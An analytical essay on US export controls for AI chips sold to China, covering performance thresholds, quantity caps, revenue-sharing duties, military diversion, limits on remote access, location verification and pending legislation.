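Since 2022, the US government has used licences to allow some chip sales to China and block others. Its rules have limited how fast an exported chip can be, how many chips a company can sell, and who can use them. The government has also asked for a share of the revenue from these sales.

The official reasons have changed along with the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented its controls of October 2022 and October 2023 as a way to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". By December 2024, when Washington added high-bandwidth memory to the controlled list, the aim had become to delay China's advanced AI and hold back its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In January 2026 Jeffrey Kessler defended H200 sales in the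 Bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying they "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The first two reasons favour denying sales, while the third favours managing them, which helps explain why the rules don't fit together well.

### Performance ceilings

A performance ceiling lets a company sell any chip below a certain speed. It makes sense if the danger comes mainly from the fastest chips and a buyer can't match them by using more of the slower ones.

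| Date | Chips above the limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | At least 4,800 TPP and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second | Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 and sold the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | At least 4,800 TPP at any link speed, with lower limits for chips that pack more performance into each square millimetre | Nvidia sold the H20 |
| April 2025 | The H20 and any chip that matches its memory or link speed | Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, and Washington reversed the policy in July |
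| January 2026 | At least 21,000 TPP or 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth | Nvidia could apply to sell the H200 |

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 that applied to chips of its density. Nvidia broke no rule by designing it that way. Engineers who know the limit will build the best chip it permits, and if the formula leaves out memory bandwidth, they will improve the memory.

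Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits if the chip is below a performance limit and presume refusal if it is faster. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it appeared, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit the limit. Officials seem to have drawn the limit around existing products. AMD's MI325X has a total processing performance (TPP) of 20,919, according to National Law Review (2026), which puts it under the limit by less than half a percent.

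### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The United States used fixed speed thresholds in the 1990s, when its export rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, a company needed a licence to sell China a computer above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian use or 2,000 for military use.

*Building on the Basics* (1995), by Seymour Goodman and two colleagues at Stanford, argued that a useful limit on the speed of exported computers has to be above the speed a rival can already get elsewhere and below the speed that dangerous uses require. If the first speed rises past the second, no useful limit is left.

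Ordinary hardware soon reached the American limits. Manufacturers put more processors into business servers, and buyers could connect several small machines to do the work of a large one. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 desktop surrounded by tanks, because it was fast enough to fall under the export rules. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the civilian limit five times. By March 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 level, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months. Congress's auditors had already called the system ineffective in the title of a December 2000 report.

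Officials raised the limits because newer hardware exceeded them, whether or not nuclear weapons designers needed more computing power than before. This should worry anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of compute. It matters less to someone who cares only about the American lead, since American laboratories got faster computers too.

The same thing has begun to happen with AI chips. The October 2023 limit caught the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers. The 21,000 limit is, for now, far below the score of Nvidia's Rubin, which is about 140,000. If officials leave the limit alone, the chips China can buy will fall further behind each year, and managed sale will gradually turn into denial.

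### Selling only older generations

A limit that moves with the technology avoids this. The week he met Xi in November, Trump suggested on Fox News that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

This policy assumes a country is safe as long as it stays ahead. China's chips would improve as fast as America's, only later. If a kind of cyberattack takes a certain amount of compute, a three-year lag keeps China from having enough for at most three more years. That delay matters more in a short contest than in a long one.

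### Quantity caps

A limit on each chip's performance doesn't stop a buyer from ordering a million slower chips, so officials have also tried to limit quantity. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given most countries, though not China, an allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) each over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. It would also have required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration formally removed both provisions in November 2026.

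The January 2026 policy ties China's quantity to America's. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the number that the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The exporter also has to certify that:

- American customers won't have to wait longer for existing or new orders;
- the sale won't use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

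These terms reflect a concern with relative gains. China can have at most one H200 for every two that go to the United States, and American companies have newer chips as well. But the cap applies to each product separately and doesn't count the chips China makes, rents or smuggles (about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, in Epoch AI's central estimate). A government worried about how many automated hackers China could run would want to limit China's total compute, which no export rule can do directly.

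The cap has hardly been tested. Washington licensed nearly 900,000 chips in six months, but Beijing held back imports and Nvidia sold far fewer.

### Payments to the government

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% or more, but the Commerce Department published no rule with these terms at the time. The agreement can't have raised much money, because Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and the government's share would have been $7.5 million.

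When Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025, he raised the government's share to 25%, according to JD Supra. This time the government collects the money as an import duty. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States and pays a 25% duty on them under a presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). An independent American laboratory then tests a sample from each batch, and Nvidia ships the chips to China. Nvidia can't easily avoid sending the chips through the United States, because the Bureau of Industry and Security still presumes it will refuse licenses for chips that go to China from anywhere else.

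The roundabout route is probably meant to avoid two legal prohibitions. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Supreme Court struck down two such taxes in the 1990s. The 2018 export control law also forbids the government from charging for licence applications. A duty on imports is, at least formally, neither an export tax nor an application fee.

A 25% charge on the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in the October 2026 quarter would have brought the US government up to $600 million. The country gained if Chinese buyers covered the charge by paying higher prices, which may also have discouraged some purchases. If Nvidia accepted a lower profit instead, the money only moved from an American company to the American government.

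Economists often recommend charging for a harm that buyers and sellers ignore. This works well for factory smoke, because each ton does a roughly known amount of damage and the money can pay for it. The harm from a chip sale is more likely to be either close to nothing or enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that losing a contest over AI would cost the United States $10 trillion. Then the $600 million payment covers the expected harm only if the quarter's sales raised the chance of losing by less than about 1 in 17,000. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the payment is a poor reason to allow a sale that would otherwise be too dangerous.

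A flat-rate charge on licensed sales makes more sense when the sales would be acceptable without it, because the public then shares the profit. But the government then profits from the trade it is supposed to police. A company that ranks videos also pays the same rate as one that trains models for cyberattacks.

### Whether civilian sales stay civilian

The January 2026 policy excludes military users and military uses. A Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, secure its building and limit who can use the chips remotely, and the exporter must give the US government a list of remote users in China and seven other places. These rules presuppose that a civilian company can keep its chips, and what it makes with them, away from China's armed forces.

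The best public evidence comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, which reads the contracts that Chinese military units publish.

| CSET study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) | 343 AI contracts, from about 66,000 military purchase records of 2020 | Only 8% of the 273 suppliers were on American export control or sanctions lists |
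| *Silicon Twist* (2022) | 24 contracts from 2020 that included AI chips | Nearly all of the 97 chips that the researchers could identify were American designs |
| *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) | 2,857 notices of AI contracts from 2023 and 2024 | Nearly three quarters of the 338 organisations with two or more contracts were companies outside the traditional state defence industry |

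Public contracts leave out secret purchases, and those from 2020 predate the chip controls, so many of those sales may have been legal. But Reuters found in January 2024 that Chinese state bodies had kept buying small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. The Harbin Institute of Technology, a university already on the US Entity List, bought six A100s in May 2023. The purchase records are evidence against the sensible argument by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that China's armed forces won't rely on American chips because Washington could cut them off.

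End-user rules fail to stop such purchases because the quantities are so small. The 24 contracts in *Silicon Twist* averaged about four chips each, few enough for a reseller to carry in a suitcase. If 1% of a sale of 96,000 H200s were diverted, military buyers could get 960 chips, about ten times as many as CSET identified in the contracts from 2020. Those chips would make up less than a tenth of a 10,000-chip training cluster. A cluster of that size also needs about 13 megawatts of electricity, thousands of network parts and a specialised building, so it is much harder to hide. Export rules can therefore do more to limit large-scale training than to keep small numbers of chips from an army.

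The armed forces may not need the chips. When a company like DeepSeek trains a model on licensed or rented chips and publishes the weights, a military laboratory can download the model and run it on Huawei hardware. Checks on the buyer's customers would not catch this, because the laboratory receives nothing that the export rule covers. End-user conditions can stop an army from owning many American chips, but a rule meant to limit what Chinese models can do would have to address who trains them and with how much compute.

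Chinese companies can also design their own chips and order them from a foreign factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories and packaging companies to check for such orders and to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show that it isn't. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to show this.

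### Limits on remote access

Because the ban on sales to Chinese-headquartered firms didn't clearly cover renting chips, data centres in South-East Asia grew partly to serve those firms. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress expected foreign data centres to provide 24% of China's compute by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three quarters of that capacity was in South-East Asia. The institute's estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents rented abroad is roughly ten times what Nvidia's licensed sales in one quarter could have added.

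The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that give Chinese firms more than 12 million TPP. For H100s or H200s, with a TPP of 15,832 each, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre reaches the limit with 223 B300 chips. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A data centre that already has its chips needs permission before it starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. One that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Officials consider each application individually.

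Chip sellers have to know who their customers' customers are. If a data centre operator won't disclose who owns the companies it serves, the seller must assume that the owners are subject to the restrictions, according to National Law Review.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees an unusually high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports monthly on who received which chips, according to another article in National Law Review (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

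The threshold reflects the belief that compute is dangerous only in large amounts, wherever it is. It is hard to say whether 750 chips is the right amount. DeepSeek reported that training its December 2024 model, V3, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, and H800s calculate as fast as H100s. That would take five months on 750 chips, so the rule would let a patient developer repeat a training run that was impressive two years ago. Kimi K3 was reportedly trained on 4,500 Blackwell chips, which is at least 13 times the limit. A company could also rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for training but good enough for serving a finished model.

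The limit will become outdated, as the supercomputer limits did. Only 86 Rubin chips reach it, and if TPP per chip grows as fast over the next four years as it did from the H100 to Rubin, about 10 chips will be enough by 2030, so the limit will apply to smaller and smaller customers. It will also provide less protection, because better algorithms will let developers do more with the same 12 million TPP.

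The rule has two other odd results. It doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. And because the January 2026 policy remains in force, a Chinese company could in principle get licensed H200s for its own building, while its supplier in Malaysia needs a licence to rent it 758 of them. Part of the reason for restricting rentals too is that foreign data centres also offer Blackwell chips, which the US government won't let Nvidia sell to China.

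The legal basis for regulating rented computing is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority to do so. The bureau now holds that renting to Chinese companies could already break an October 2023 rule. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable when applied to past deals. Data centre owners who relied on the bureau's earlier advice that its rules didn't cover renting have some reason to feel badly treated.

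Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), though the Commerce Department has to enforce it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before about the department's delays in restricting some of Nvidia's sales. The congressional Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as calling the rule "an important step".

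### Location checks

The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that exported AI chips stay where their licences allow. One way to do this is to time a chip's reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. It could be in Malaysia but not in China, which is more than twice as far. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so the method is hard to fool unless someone copies the secret key the chip uses to sign its messages.

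Location checks would help against smuggling, but they wouldn't stop a rival from using chips remotely. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if all its users were in Shenzhen. The checks also couldn't locate a chip that its owner keeps offline, although its failure to respond could prompt an inspection.

Nvidia has developed optional software of this kind, but the idea has already somewhat reduced trust in the company in China. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or switched off remotely, and cited the American proposals. A feature that reassures Washington therefore gives Beijing another reason to refuse the chips, which is a problem for supporters of managed sale.

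### Trading controls for other concessions

The US government has already linked chip sales to other trade issues, most clearly in July 2025, when it let H20 sales resume as part of a deal on magnets. Whether it should do so depends on how much harm the sales would do. Exchanging a shipment of H200s for a reliable supply of rare earths is ordinary bargaining if the chips do little harm, but no trade concession would justify the sale if advanced AI could give a rival a decisive advantage.

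Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that both American administrations wrongly treated chips as a prize to withhold or trade. Its main reasons are that better algorithms and smuggling weaken hardware controls, and that frequent changes leave allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. The first is an odd reason not to bargain, since a country should be glad to trade away a control that is losing value. The second is better, because the Dutch government has given up sales at Washington's request and will be less willing to do so again if Washington trades similar concessions for its own benefit.

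Chips sold in such a bargain work for years, while the current trade truce between the United States and China runs only to 10 January 2027. China can restrict minerals again after the chips have arrived. If Beijing gets chips by restricting minerals, it also learns that the threat works.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Trump had reportedly put off tougher chip limits, and told reporters that week, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." Neither his opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to Head Topics. The leaders agreed to draw up a plan for stable relations but left the chip dispute unresolved. The Straits Times expected them to meet again in Miami in December (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

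China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, but only if Washington insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). One obvious option was to resume China's ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. But Beijing seems to have taken no specific countermeasure to the chip rule by 4 December.

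Nvidia stopped shipping H200 chips to China on the same day as the ministry's threat and gave no reason. Colette Kress didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls that day, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the next chief executive would have to "navigate those waters very carefully", The Straits Times reported. The main experiment in managed sale had stopped eleven months after Trump announced it, although no government had cancelled it and the January policy still allowed sales to approved Chinese buyers.

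### Bills in Congress

Presidents have reversed several of these rules as easily as they made them. The pending bills would make some limits harder to undo.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks | Still moving through Congress in late April 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department clear power over rented computing | Passed the House in January 2026 |
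| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review and block chip sales much as it can block arms sales | Passed a House committee in January 2026 |
| Gain AI Act | Give American buyers priority over Chinese ones | Passed the Senate in the 2025 defence bill, but negotiators dropped it |

Senator Scott has let three export-control bills join this year's defence bill, but negotiators can still remove them before the final vote, as they did with the Gain AI Act. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the outgoing Congress, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.
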